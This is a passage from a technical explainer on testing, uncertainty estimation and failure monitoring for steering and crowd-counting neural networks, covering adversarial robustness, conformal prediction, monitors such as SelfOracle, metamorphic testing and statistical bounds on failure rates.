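| 3 steps | 20,883 | 236 | 5,048 | 47 |
| 5 steps | 49,628 | 327 | 11,538 | 55 |

The ordinary network's bounds are useless because they allow an error of 49,628 people on photographs that average about 500. The calculation can't rule out an error that large, but this doesn't show that anyone could cause one. Training for tight bounds made them far more informative. On the Shanghai streets of Part B, the guaranteed worst case after a change of one step was 39 people, only four more than the error on unaltered images. But the training raised the error on unaltered images by 41%, from 25 to 35, and a worst case of 39 is nearly twice the tolerance of 20.

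A counter can have tight bounds and still be inaccurate. One that reports 500 people for every photograph has the tightest possible bounds, because no alteration can change its answer. The guarantee also covers only small changes to each pixel. It doesn't apply to fog, a tilted camera or a banner across part of the crowd, which all change many pixels by far more than five steps.

### From altered pixels to a real street

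Chernikova, Deng and Wu's teams all altered images in software after the camera had recorded them. To do the same, an attacker would need access to the car's internal network or its computer. An alteration of one brightness step would almost certainly be lost on a printed sign, because the printer, the light and camera noise change colours by more than that. Distance also makes an attack through a printed sign harder, because a sign 30 metres away covers a ninth of the pixels it covers at 10 metres, and motion blur removes further detail.

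Physical alterations therefore have to be larger and are usually visible. Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) noted in *Simple physical adversarial examples against end-to-end autonomous driving models* that demonstrations with physical consequences were scarce. A related paper, *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), studies lines painted on the road in a simulator, which includes distance and motion but not real paint, changing daylight or a real lens. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2020) came closer to real conditions in *DeepBillboard* by testing steering networks with physical billboards. A billboard has to mislead the network over many frames as the car approaches, which is much harder than misleading it in a single frame.

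Qiming Wu cites earlier work in which a patch inserted into an image misled several crowd-counting networks, including some whose internal details the attackers did not know. A person could print and carry such a patch.

An altered prediction also has to move the vehicle far enough to cause harm. *WIP* (2021), a work-in-progress paper, found a lack of systematic methods for tracing how an altered image affects the vehicle's movements. *AD²* (2026) still describes research on deliberate alterations in closed-loop driving as very limited. There is therefore strong evidence that small digital changes can mislead steering networks, but much less that someone at the roadside could make a current car crash.

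### Whether simpler models resist better

In the published comparisons, larger neural networks tended to resist deliberate alterations better. Deng and colleagues found that VGG-16, the largest of their three, best resisted the weakest alteration. Chernikova and colleagues trained Epoch and a much enlarged PilotNet to choose between left, straight and right. To fool the network on every image, an attacker had to change each pixel by an average of about one brightness step for Epoch and more than half the brightness range for the enlarged PilotNet.

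A weakness particular to Epoch could explain much of the apparent benefit of size, because so few networks were tested. Epoch was the most fragile network in all three studies that included it, whether the images contained rain, fog or deliberate changes. In Deng's tests, PilotNet resisted the weakest alteration better than Epoch did, although it had only a fifth as many weights. None of Deng's networks did well against the stronger alterations.

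None of these teams tested a method without a neural network, such as a lane detector that finds bright stripes by their contrast with the road. The weaknesses of such methods are easier to predict, but they may also be easier to exploit. Someone could mislead the lane detector by painting a false stripe on the road, without knowing its code. A crowd counter based on foreground area would be unaffected by changes too faint to register as foreground, but anyone could inflate its count by spreading out a tarpaulin.

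## Uncertainty estimates and failure warnings

A crowd counter may return 410 for a sharp photograph of a square and 410 again for one taken through fog, with nothing in the output to show that the second count is less reliable. Ordinary training compares a single output with a single true value, so the network does not learn to estimate how wrong its output might be. A classifier at least gives each category a probability. However, *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018) reports that these probabilities can be high even for images far from the training data.

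A regressor can return a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 375 to 445 people with 90% probability. Coverage is the share of images whose interval contains the true value. Intervals with a stated probability of 90% are calibrated if their coverage is also 90%. If coverage is only 60%, the intervals are too narrow and the method is overconfident.

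### A second output for the size of the error

The simplest method gives the network a second output, σ, for the typical size of its error on images like this one. Training then minimises the Gaussian loss:

loss = ln σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

Here μ is the prediction and y is the true value. A larger σ reduces the penalty for an error but adds a separate penalty that grows with σ. The loss is lowest when σ equals the size of the error. For example, if the prediction is off by 20 people, the loss is 9.6 with a σ of 5, 3.5 with a σ of 20 and 4.4 with a σ of 80. A 90% interval runs from μ − 1.645σ to μ + 1.645σ.

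The same loss can stop a network from learning difficult images. The gradient each image contributes to the prediction μ is proportional to (y − μ)/σ². If two images both have an error of 20 people, the gradient from one with a σ of 50 is a hundred times smaller than from one with a σ of 5. A network that fits sharp bends badly early in training can learn to predict a large σ for them and barely improve afterwards.

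Images with a large predicted σ have less influence on μ during training. This is appropriate if their labels are noisy, but harmful if σ is large because the model fits those images poorly. Developers can counteract it by multiplying each image's loss by σ² and treating that factor as a constant when computing gradients, so that μ is trained as it would be under squared error. They can also train μ first and σ afterwards.

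Adding a variance output doesn't always make predictions less accurate. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, trained networks with and without one on six collections of real images. On validation images, the networks with a variance output had a lower MAE on four collections and a higher MAE on two. But the width of the intervals could vary greatly between training runs. For skin lesion area, the width averaged 535 pixels, with a standard deviation of 215.

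### The dispute over evidential regression

*Deep evidential regression* tries to separate noise in the true values from doubt about the prediction, using a single network. The network outputs a prediction γ and three further numbers, ν, α and β, which give:

noise = β / (α − 1)
doubt = β / (ν(α − 1))

The number ν acts as an amount of evidence. It should be small for unfamiliar images, which makes the doubt large.

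The data can't determine this split between noise and doubt. For a given γ and α, the fit to the true values depends on ν and β only through β(1 + ν)/ν. With α = 2, the settings ν = 1, β = 1 and ν = 4, β = 1.6 both make this expression equal 2, so they fit the data equally well. But the first gives a noise of 1 and a doubt of 1, while the second gives a noise of 1.6 and a doubt of 0.4. The split therefore depends on an extra penalty in the loss, which discourages a high ν where the error is large. Developers choose the strength of this penalty.

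In the method's defence, the data determine the total, which is 2 in both cases. The doubt can also be useful if it tends to rise on unfamiliar images, even when its exact value means little, but developers would have to test it like any other warning signal.

### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. They tend to agree on images like those in the training data and may disagree on others. If each of M networks outputs a prediction μₘ and a variance σₘ², the combined variance is

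σ̂² = (1/M) Σₘ [(μₘ − μ̂)² + σₘ²]

where μ̂ is the average prediction. Suppose five networks predict 380, 400, 410, 420 and 440 people, each with a σ of 15. Their predictions have a variance of 400, and adding 15² gives 625, so the combined σ is 25. The 90% interval is 410 ± 41, compared with ± 25 for a single network. The cost is five times the computation, and five networks trained on the same photographs can still make the same mistake.

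Dropout sampling imitates an ensemble with one network. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. If they leave it on and run the same image through the network many times, the outputs differ, and their spread can be used as a measure of uncertainty. Michelmore and colleagues ran each image through the network 128 times and kept up with a simulator that sent six frames a second.

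### Quantile outputs

A network can also output the two ends of the interval directly. For a 90% interval, the true value should fall below the lower end in 5% of cases and below the upper end in 95%. The network can learn both ends with the asymmetric loss described earlier for crowd counts. Weighting each missed person 19 times as heavily as each extra one gives the upper end, and reversing the weights gives the lower end.

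These intervals don't assume a bell curve, so they can extend further up than down for a dense crowd with many hidden people. They don't solve the problem of the forked road, though, because a 90% interval there runs from about −15 to 15 degrees and includes the angles that steer into the barrier in the middle.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

None of these methods guarantees its stated coverage, because each depends on how well the network has learned. Conformal prediction adds a guarantee by measuring errors on images that played no part in training. For 90% intervals, the basic procedure is:

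1. Train the network and set aside n further images with known true values, called the calibration set.
2. Calculate the absolute error on each calibration image and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply n + 1 by 0.9 and round up to get a whole number k.
4. Take the k-th smallest error, q.
5. For each new image with prediction ŷ, return the interval from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

With 99 calibration images, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 35 people, a prediction of 410 gives an interval of 375 to 445. With fewer than nine images, k is larger than n, so the procedure can't produce a finite interval.

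The guarantee requires the calibration and test images to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Random draws from the same source meet this condition. The error on a test image is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 errors, so it is among the k smallest with probability at least k/(n + 1), here 90%. The guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate, but the intervals will be wide.

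The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration images, the coverage that a particular set achieves on later images varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 999 images, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

Video makes uncertainty estimates look more reliable than they are, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, while the next drive may be on another road or in different weather. Developers should therefore set aside whole drives for calibration and use the number of drives, not frames, as the sample size.

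The basic procedure gives every image an interval of the same width. A variant starts from a network's own intervals, such as those formed by quantile outputs. It measures how far each true value falls outside its interval, counting the distance as negative if the value is inside, and applies steps 2 to 4 to these distances. Each interval is then widened by q at both ends, or narrowed if q is negative. If q is 12 people, an interval of 380 to 440 becomes 368 to 452.

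### Ninety percent on average

Even a correct guarantee covers only the average image. Suppose that 95% of frames show straight road and 5% show bends, and that the intervals contain the true steering angle in 94% of the straight frames but only 14% of the bends:

0.95 × 94% + 0.05 × 14% = 90%

The intervals have the target coverage overall but miss the true value on 86% of the bends. This is likely when all intervals have the same width, because the many small errors on straight road largely determine q.

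Developers can run the procedure separately for straight road and bends, so that each group has its own 90% guarantee. This requires enough calibration images of bends and a way to assign a new frame to a group without knowing its true angle. Developers could use a map or the network's own prediction for the assignment, but if they use the prediction, a bend predicted to be straight would get the narrow interval meant for straight road.

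### What happened when the images changed

Gustafsson and colleagues tested how well intervals survive a distribution shift. They assembled eight image datasets, each with a single number to predict, and added variants of the two synthetic ones to make twelve tests. All images were 64 by 64 pixels, and every method used the same standard network, ResNet-34. The team adjusted all intervals to cover exactly 90% of a validation set resembling the training images. The table shows the coverage on nine of the test sets, in percent:

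| Quantity and shift | Conformal | Ensemble | Variance | Variance ensemble | Quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cells, no shift | 91 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Angle of a chair, no shift | 91 | 91 | 90 | 91 | 91 |
| Number of cells, wider range | 55 | 50 | 54 | 59 | 52 |
| Wealth from satellite images, new countries | 87 | 87 | 84 | 87 | 82 |
| Heart volume, fuller hearts | 60 | 71 | 73 | 80 | 71 |
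| Brain tumour area, new scans | 89 | 88 | 87 | 87 | 88 |
| Skin lesion area, another country | 71 | 74 | 80 | 82 | 72 |
| Area of cell nuclei, other hospitals | 84 | 81 | 59 | 55 | 68 |
| Building area, another continent | 64 | 77 | 70 | 81 | 76 |

Every method was calibrated when there was no distribution shift, but under a shift none reached 90% coverage on any of the real datasets. The worst intervals missed the true value more than four times as often as they should have. Conformal prediction did no better than the others overall, because its guarantee no longer applied once the test images came from a different distribution than the calibration images. Gustafsson and colleagues warn that such guarantees can create a false sense of security.

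The cell test is the closest to crowd counting. The networks were trained on images with 51 to 150 cells and tested on images with 1 to 200. If the test counts are evenly spread, half of them lie outside the training range. A conformal coverage of 55% would then be consistent with about 90% coverage for counts inside that range and only about 20% for counts outside it. The heart test is similar to training a crowd counter on sparse crowds and testing it on dense ones, because the networks were trained on hearts at the end of a contraction and tested on hearts full of blood.

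Combining an ensemble with variance outputs gave the best coverage for hearts, skin lesions and buildings but the worst for cell nuclei, and the team could not explain why. A method's average rank is therefore weak evidence about how it will perform on a new camera. The team did not test dropout sampling or evidential regression, and left more powerful networks to later work. None of the datasets involves steering or crowds.

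### Error against rejection rate

A system can reject its most uncertain predictions and pass those images to a person or another method. To judge an uncertainty score for this purpose, developers sort the test images by the score, remove the most uncertain share, and calculate the error on the rest. Repeating this for every share gives a curve of error against rejection rate.

Suppose a counter is wrong by 5 people on each of eight images, by 40 on a ninth and by 60 on a tenth, for an MAE of 14. Rejecting the two worst images lowers the MAE to 5, the best possible result at a rejection rate of 20%. If an uncertainty score instead leads to rejecting the image with the error of 60 and one with an error of 5, the MAE falls to 9.4. Random rejection leaves it at 14 on average, so a useful score has to produce a curve well below that.

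The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be the same if every interval were ten times too narrow. Developers therefore also need to check the intervals' coverage. They should also record which images the system rejects, because a crowd counter that rejects every dense crowd may have an excellent curve but be useless to stewards.

Gustafsson and colleagues combined rejection with the variance network. They modelled how the network's internal features were distributed over the training images and rejected any test image whose features were too unusual. The limit let through 95% of the validation images:

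| Test | Coverage, all images | Share accepted | Coverage, accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cells, wider range | 54% | 54% | 89% |
| Heart volume | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| Skin lesion area | 80% | 85% | 82% |
| Area of cell nuclei | 59% | 91% | 60% |
| Building area | 70% | 65% | 77% |

The method worked almost perfectly on synthetic cells, where it rejected about as many images as lay outside the training range. On real images, it rejected up to a third with little benefit. Rejecting images based on disagreement within an ensemble sometimes made results worse. For heart volume, rejecting the 31% of images with the most disagreement lowered the variance ensemble's coverage from 80% to 76%.

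### Monitors that watch the camera image

A warning system, or monitor, can also run alongside a regressor without changing it. Stocco and colleagues' SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Because the autoencoder learns only from normal driving, it should rebuild unfamiliar scenes less accurately than familiar ones. SelfOracle raises an alarm when the rebuilding error, averaged over recent frames so that one odd frame doesn't trigger it, exceeds a limit. To set the limit, the team fitted a gamma distribution (a lopsided curve for positive values) to the errors from normal driving and chose the value that only 5% or 1% of them should exceed.

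They tested SelfOracle in Udacity's simulator on three steering networks and three tracks, with darkness, rain, snow and fog of varying strength. An alarm counted as a success only if it came in a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. These are the results for the autoencoder that caught the most failures at the looser limit:

| Intended false-alarm rate | Failures caught | False alarms, altered conditions | False alarms, normal conditions |
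|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 56% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

The false-alarm rates are shares of three-second windows, so in normal driving SelfOracle would raise a false alarm about once a minute at the looser limit and about once every 25 minutes at the stricter one. In altered conditions, only 405 of the 1,432 alarms at the looser limit came before a failure. The 1% false-alarm rate that the paper's introduction gives alongside the 77% doesn't match these results. The input check from an earlier tool, DeepRoad, caught 33% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 9.7% in altered conditions.

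The paper also reports that SelfOracle could predict failures up to six seconds ahead. Its developers urge caution about this result because the simulated weather worsened gradually, so the images were already unusual well before each failure. There would be no such early signs if a child suddenly stepped into the road.

This kind of monitor detects unusual images rather than wrong predictions. It could raise an alarm at a new roadside mural even though the steering is fine, and it would not flag an ordinary-looking bend that the network handles badly. It may also miss the deliberate alterations described earlier, since changing each pixel by one brightness step barely affects the rebuilding error.

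### Monitors that watch the network

Another approach is to train a second network to predict the first one's errors. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang, 2019) does this for a version of PilotNet. The second network receives a saliency map, an image that highlights the parts of the camera frame that most influenced the steering. If the highlights lie on a hedge instead of the edge of the road, the steering is probably unreliable. The researchers made the maps with a deliberately undertrained PilotNet, because an accurate one makes too few errors for the second network to learn from.

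They counted a steering error above 5 degrees as a failure and measured how many failures the second network caught:

| Steering-wheel angle | From the saliency map | From the camera image |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30° to 60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60° to 90° | 68% | 68% |

The saliency map helped most at small angles, where most driving takes place, but the monitor still missed more than half of the failures there. Mohseni and colleagues did not report false alarms. Without them, these percentages can't show whether the monitor is useful, because an alarm that was always on would catch every failure. The limit of 5 degrees is about three times the tolerance derived earlier for a constant steering-wheel error at 72 km/h.

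Michelmore and colleagues used dropout sampling to look for signs of a coming crash. They built two versions of PilotNet for the Udacity simulator, a regressor and a classifier that chose among 200 steering ranges of a quarter of a degree each. For 200 images, someone judged whether the predicted angle would keep the car on the road for about three seconds.

The regressor's variance predicted unsafe angles poorly. Its AUC was 0.64, meaning that a random unsafe image had a higher variance than a random safe one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier's best signal, mutual information, had an AUC of 0.77. Mutual information is high when individual dropout runs make confident but conflicting predictions, for example when half choose left and half choose right. It is zero when every run gives left and right equal probability, so it doesn't detect ambiguity that the network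 has already learned.

In the recorded crashes, mutual information peaked between 1.2 and 5.2 seconds before the crash. It worked best as a warning of a crash three seconds later, catching 73% of crashes with false alarms at 28% of normal moments. The paper bases its claim to predict crashes up to five seconds in advance on these figures. They come from the classifier, at about 24 km/h, and the team calls them preliminary. They are not evidence that a steering regressor's variance gives the same warning.

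### Predicting whether the car will stay safe

*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) presents a predictor that uses the latest camera images and control commands to estimate the probability that the system will be safe a set number of frames later. Some versions estimate this probability directly. Others compress the images, forecast how the compressed versions will change, and judge whether the forecast scene is safe.

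The team tested eight versions on a simulated racing car, a simulated cart balancing a pole, and small physical cars that had to stay in the right-hand lane. For the racing car, the versions wrongly classed 17% to 29% of unsafe situations as safe when predicting 60 frames ahead, and 34% to 54% when predicting 180 frames ahead. The paper calls these missed warnings "false positives", which readers could mistake for false alarms.

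Mao and colleagues made their predicted probabilities of safety more reliable by correcting them on separate data. They grouped similar predictions and compared each group's average predicted probability with the share of its cases that were actually safe. For a direct predictor looking 180 frames ahead, the average gap for the racing car fell from 14 percentage points to 1. For the physical cars at 90 frames, it fell from 28 points to 7. A predictor can have a small gap and still be unable to distinguish safe moments from dangerous ones. If a car stays safe 80% of the time, a predictor that always returns 80% has no gap but never warns of danger.

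A conformal step then puts an upper bound on the gap in each group. The bounds held in 96% to 99% of tests, against a target of 95%, and averaged 9 points for the racing car. When the predicted chance of safety is 80%, the actual chance, averaged over similar predictions, is therefore roughly 71% to 89%. The guarantee assumes that every example comes from an independent run, so it doesn't cover the sequence of warnings during one drive.

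Forecasting also causes distribution shift, because the forecast images are distorted. On 500 strongly distorted racing images, the safety classifier labeled 53% of unsafe scenes as safe, compared with 0.4% on normal images. Adapting the classifier to each image, without using labels, reduced this error rate from 53% to 7%.

### What has to happen after a warning

A warning is useful only if it leaves a fallback enough time to act. At a gentle deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 24 km/h stops in 2.2 seconds, so three seconds' notice is enough. At 72 km/h, it needs 6.7 seconds and 67 metres. If a human driver has to respond, that adds reaction time, for which Ul Haq and colleagues allowed 2.7 seconds.

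The car also has to steer while it slows down, and it can't rely on the output that caused the warning. The fallback therefore needs another source of steering, such as a path planned before the warning or a lane detector with its own camera.

Because most alarms may be false, the fallback must also be safe when nothing is wrong. Braking to a halt on a motorway once a minute would be dangerous. The vehicle can slow down first and stop only if the alarm persists or a second source supports it. Halving the speed quadruples the steering tolerance and gives the monitor more time to confirm or drop the alarm. After the alarm ends, the system should require several seconds of normal readings before it returns control to the network. Otherwise, it may switch back and forth between the network and the fallback.

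Stewards using a crowd counter can act on the upper end of the interval. If a square has a limit of 450 people, they can keep the entrance open when the interval is 375 to 445, but should close it or count another way when it is 350 to 470. When the system rejects an image, the display should show that the count is missing, because leaving the last value on the screen would make a growing crowd look steady.

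Rejections will probably be most frequent when the square is fullest, because very dense crowds are rare in the training images. The venue therefore needs people or gate counters ready at those hours, before the first warning comes.

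## Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

To find failures they can fix, developers can test a regressor wherever they expect trouble, but to estimate how often it will fail in use, they need test images that represent that use. Suppose a steering network fails on 20% of foggy frames and 0.1% of clear ones, and 1% of driving takes place in fog. The network would fail on about 200 of a thousand foggy frames, but on only about three of a thousand frames picked at random from everyday driving. The foggy test is far better for finding failures, but its failure rate of 20% is about 67 times the rate in use.

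### Testing without the right answer

Software can add fog to thousands of frames, but nobody knows exactly how a driver would have steered in each one. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by checking how two predictions relate to each other. If T is a change that shouldn't affect the correct answer, such as light fog, then the prediction f should satisfy

|f(T(x)) − f(x)| ≤ tolerance

for every image x. Other relations allow the answer to change in a known way. Mirroring a road image should roughly reverse the steering angle. If someone cuts a crowd photograph in two, the counts for the halves should add up to the count for the whole.

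A network can satisfy such a relation and still be wrong. One that always predicts zero passes both steering tests, so metamorphic tests can supplement labelled images but not replace them.

*DeepTest* applies this idea to three steering networks from the Udacity challenge. The tool changes a frame's brightness or contrast, shifts, scales, shears, rotates or blurs it, or adds fog or rain with Adobe Photoshop filters. It then compares the new prediction with the driver's angle for the original frame, using the error limit described earlier. It also searches through combinations of changes and keeps those that activate units that earlier images did not, on the assumption that activating more of the network should expose more kinds of behaviour. The evidence for this assumption is mixed, because the correlation between the share of active units and the steering angle was 0.78 for one network,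 Epoch, but only about −0.1 for the other two.

With λ set to 5, the tool reported 6,339 failures. The team then looked through them for false alarms, meaning cases where the steering was actually safe:

| Change to the image | Reported failures | False alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 4,448 | 34 | 0.8% |
| Rain | 741 | 23 | 3% |
| Combinations found by the search | 820 | 46 | 6% |
| Single simple changes | 330 | 27 | 8% |

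The team judged its own tool's reports by eye and calls the check subjective, so the true number of false alarms could be higher. Some false alarms come from assuming that the correct steering angle stays the same when the image changes. If the whole image shifts sideways, the car appears to have drifted and may need to steer back. NVIDIA trained PilotNet to do this, using shifted frames with corrected steering, so a network that responds properly to a shift can fail the test.

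To limit such false alarms, the team counted a simple change only if the network's MSE on the changed images stayed within a margin ε of its MSE on the originals. This filter excludes large rotations, but it also excludes any change that the network handles badly on average, and a test should find such changes. The number of reported failures also depends on the margin, rising from 95 to 641 when ε increases from 0.01 to 0.05 with λ at 5.

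Of the 6,339 failures, 4,112 came from one network, Rambo, in fog. Rambo works from the differences between three successive frames, and fog makes those differences fainter, so a single weakness may explain most of the failures. The total doesn't represent thousands of separate problems, and it is not a failure rate.

### Generated scenes and how realistic they are

Newer tools use generative models to redraw the scene. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, compared three ways of turning simulator images into new scenes:

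- *Instruction editing* changes the whole image according to a command such as "change season to autumn".
- *Inpainting* keeps the pixels that show the road and repaints everything else from a text description.
- *Inpainting with refinement* then reworks the whole image so that the road and its new surroundings fit together, using the outlines in the original image as a guide.

Any method that redraws the road can change its shape, and then the original steering angle no longer applies. The team therefore used another network to mark the road before and after the change, and discarded the new image if the two road areas differed too much. The share of false positives, meaning invalid images that the check accepted, was as low as 3%.

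A generated image counted as valid if the road kept its shape, which is weak evidence that the scene resembles anything a camera would record. Between 52% and 99% of the images were valid, depending on the method. Inpainting did best, as expected, because it copies the road unchanged. Copying the road also limits how realistic the images can be, because a snowy landscape may surround a dry road. The simulated car also keeps its normal grip in snow.

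Diffusion models take seconds per image and may render consecutive frames quite differently. Baresi and colleagues solved both problems by training a faster network to imitate the diffusion model's output. They ran this network inside a simulator and found 600 failures in four lane-keeping systems, about 20 times as many as with the simulator's own weather and lighting.

Other generators also produce unusable images. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) examined five of them with 220 human assessors. Automated checks accepted 84% of the generated images as valid, but even valid images did not always keep their expected label. The study covered only classifiers. The problem is probably worse for regressors, because a slight distortion that doesn't change the label of a stop sign does change the correct steering angle for a bend.

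Developers can also predict which real frames are fragile without generating new versions of each one. Zhong and colleagues trained a second network to make this prediction from a steering network's internal features. Its highest F1 score across three steering networks was 78.9%. F1 combines the share of fragile frames found with the share of warnings that were correct. Developers could use these predictions to decide which frames to examine first.

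### Grouping failures by cause

After a search has produced thousands of failing images, engineers need to know what the images have in common. Attaoui and colleagues compared 99 ways of sorting failing images into clusters of similar ones. The one they recommend works as follows:

1. The image classifier VGG-16 converts each failing image into a long list of features.
2. A method called UMAP compresses each list into a few numbers while keeping similar images close together.
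3. A method called DBSCAN forms a cluster wherever many images lie close together and leaves isolated images out.
4. An engineer looks at a few images from each cluster and works out what they share.

To test whether the clusters match real causes, the team created failures with known causes. They took images that a network had handled correctly and altered them until it failed. They did this for six networks used in cars. Four were classifiers that monitor people inside the car, one predicted steering angles, and one predicted the positions of other cars. For the steering network, they made 90 failing images for each of four causes (noise, blur, darkness and wrong scaling) and mixed in 90 ordinary failures.

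The purity of a cluster is the share of its images that have its most common cause. The team considered a planted cause found if it accounted for at least 90% of the images in some cluster. These are the results for the recommended method:

| Test | Average purity | Causes found |
|---|---|---|
| All six networks | 94% | 97% |
| Steering network only | 98% | 100% |
| Causes behind at least 18% of failures | 100% | 100% |
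| Causes behind fewer than 18% of failures | 94% | 85% |

Rare causes of failure are harder to find because DBSCAN may treat a handful of similar images as outliers. None of the methods did well when a cause accounted for less than 5% of the failures. This is a serious gap for safety because a rare cause may be the most dangerous one.

The method also splits causes into many clusters. It produced 37 for the four steering causes, so engineers would see each problem about nine times. K-means, another clustering method, produced far fewer clusters but found only 52% to 69% of the planted causes across the six networks. The extra clusters seem an acceptable drawback, especially as the team had found in an earlier user study that five images per cluster were enough to identify the cause.

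Blur and darkness affect the whole image and are easy to see, so these success rates may not carry over to subtler causes, such as a bend just beyond the top of a hill. The team also tested failures it had not planted, but only in three classifiers. The recommended method found every known cause of those failures, with an average purity of 87%, but under a less strict rule for counting a cause as found.

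A feature shared by many failing images isn't necessarily the cause of the failures, so engineers should check how common it is among the images that the network handled correctly. For example, if 60% of the failing images show dusk, but so do 60% of all images, the network fails no more often at dusk than at other times.

### Choosing which images to label

To estimate a failure rate, developers need labelled images from actual use, and labelling can be slow. The 1,535 photographs in UCF-QNRF took 2,000 hours of work, about 1.3 hours each, so labelling 200 photographs of dense crowds might take 260 hours. Choosing the 200 at random gives an unbiased estimate but may reveal few failures.

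Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, show how to favour suspicious images and still get a fair estimate. Each unlabelled image i first receives a score χᵢ that should be higher where the network is more likely to fail. For steering, the team tried an autoencoder's rebuilding error and a "surprise" score, which is high when the network's internal activations are unlike those for the training images. In the simplest version, the chance of picking image i on each draw is

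πᵢ = χᵢ / Σⱼ χⱼ

and the estimate of the mean squared error is

MSE ≈ (1 / nN) Σᵢ δᵢ² / πᵢ

where N is the number of available images, n is the number of draws, and δᵢ is the error on a drawn image. Dividing by πᵢ gives less weight to images that the sampling favours. Replacing δᵢ² with 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise gives the failure rate.

Suppose a camera has recorded 10,000 images and developers can label 200:

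| Images | Number | Score | Failure rate | Expected draws | Expected failures | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,000 | 1 | 1% | 100 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Unusual | 1,000 | 9 | 20% | 100 | 20 | 0.2 |

The sample contains 21 failures, so the unweighted failure rate is 10.5%. The correct, weighted rate is (1 × 1.8 + 20 × 0.2) / 200, or 2.9%. A random sample of 200 would contain only about six failures, and its estimate would be slightly less precise, with a standard error of 1.2 percentage points instead of 1.0.

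The advantage disappears if the score is misleading. If ordinary and unusual images both failed 2.9% of the time, the standard error would rise to 1.5 points, because each failure on an ordinary image would count nine times as much as one on an unusual image. Guerriero and colleagues found that one of their more complicated methods sometimes gave very inaccurate estimates for this reason.

The team tested eight sampling methods on two versions of PilotNet, using the 5,614 frames of Udacity's test clip. The table shows how many errors of at least 12.5 degrees a sample of 200 frames contained on average:

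| Network | Random sampling | Guided by surprise | Guided by an autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.7 | 32.7 | 18.1 or 19.1 |
| With dropout | 9.8 | 31.9 | 11.4 or 12.1 |

The guided columns refer to the simple version described above. The surprise score roughly doubled the number of large errors found for one network and tripled it for the other. The autoencoders, which respond to unusual images rather than wrong predictions, helped little.

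Most of the eight methods, including random sampling, estimated the overall error about equally well, so the main benefit of the surprise score was finding more failures for the same labelling effort. Large errors were common here, at 5% to 9% of frames in a random sample. When failures are much rarer, a random sample of 200 frames may contain none.

### What zero failures can prove

A test without failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

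p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such tests would finish without a failure. One failure would raise the bound to about 0.16%, and two would raise it to 0.21%.

Whether a 0.1% failure rate is low enough depends on what counts as a trial. If a trial is one frame at 20 frames a second, 0.1% means a bad frame every 50 seconds on average. If each trial is an hour of driving, 0.1% means one failure per 1,000 hours, and showing this takes 3,000 hours without a failure. A venue that checks its crowd counter at 50 events and finds no failures can only claim that the counter fails at fewer than about 6% of events.

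The bound also requires developers to freeze the network and choose the trials before seeing the results. If they retrain the network on the failures and repeat the test with the same images, a result with no failures is little evidence of how the network will perform on new images. The bound doesn't apply to a search such as DeepTest's either, because its images don't represent normal driving.

### Frames are not independent trials

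If a steering network had no failures on Udacity's 5,614 test frames, the formula would give an upper bound of 0.05% on its failure rate. But those frames come from a clip that lasts only 4 minutes and 41 seconds. If a new situation arises every five seconds, the clip contains about 56 situations, and the bound rises to about 5%. Even 5% is too optimistic for driving in general, because every situation comes from one drive. No calculation on this clip can show how the network would perform on another road or in the rain. The DeepSample results for steering have the same limit, because they measure only how well a sample represents the clip.

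With several drives, developers can estimate how much information the frames contain. If there are n frames in total and m in each drive, and the errors of two frames from the same drive have an average correlation of ρ, the frames are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones when estimating the average error. With 20 drives of 1,000 frames each and a correlation of only 0.1, the 20,000 frames are worth about 200. Recording ten times as many frames of the same drives would add almost nothing, while 20 more drives would double the figure.

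Resampling by drive accounts for this dependence without a formula. Suppose a network has MAEs of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 3.0 degrees on five drives of equal length, or 1.2 degrees on average. Developers draw five drives at random, allowing repeats, and calculate the average MAE. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages run from about 0.7 to 2.1 degrees. Resampling individual frames would give a range of a few hundredths of a degree around 1.2, which would hide how much the result depends on one bad drive. Five drives are still too few for a reliable range, because a sixth could be worse than any of them.

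Developers should resample whole cameras if a crowd counter will run on new cameras, and days or events if it will stay on one camera.

### Near-duplicates in the test set

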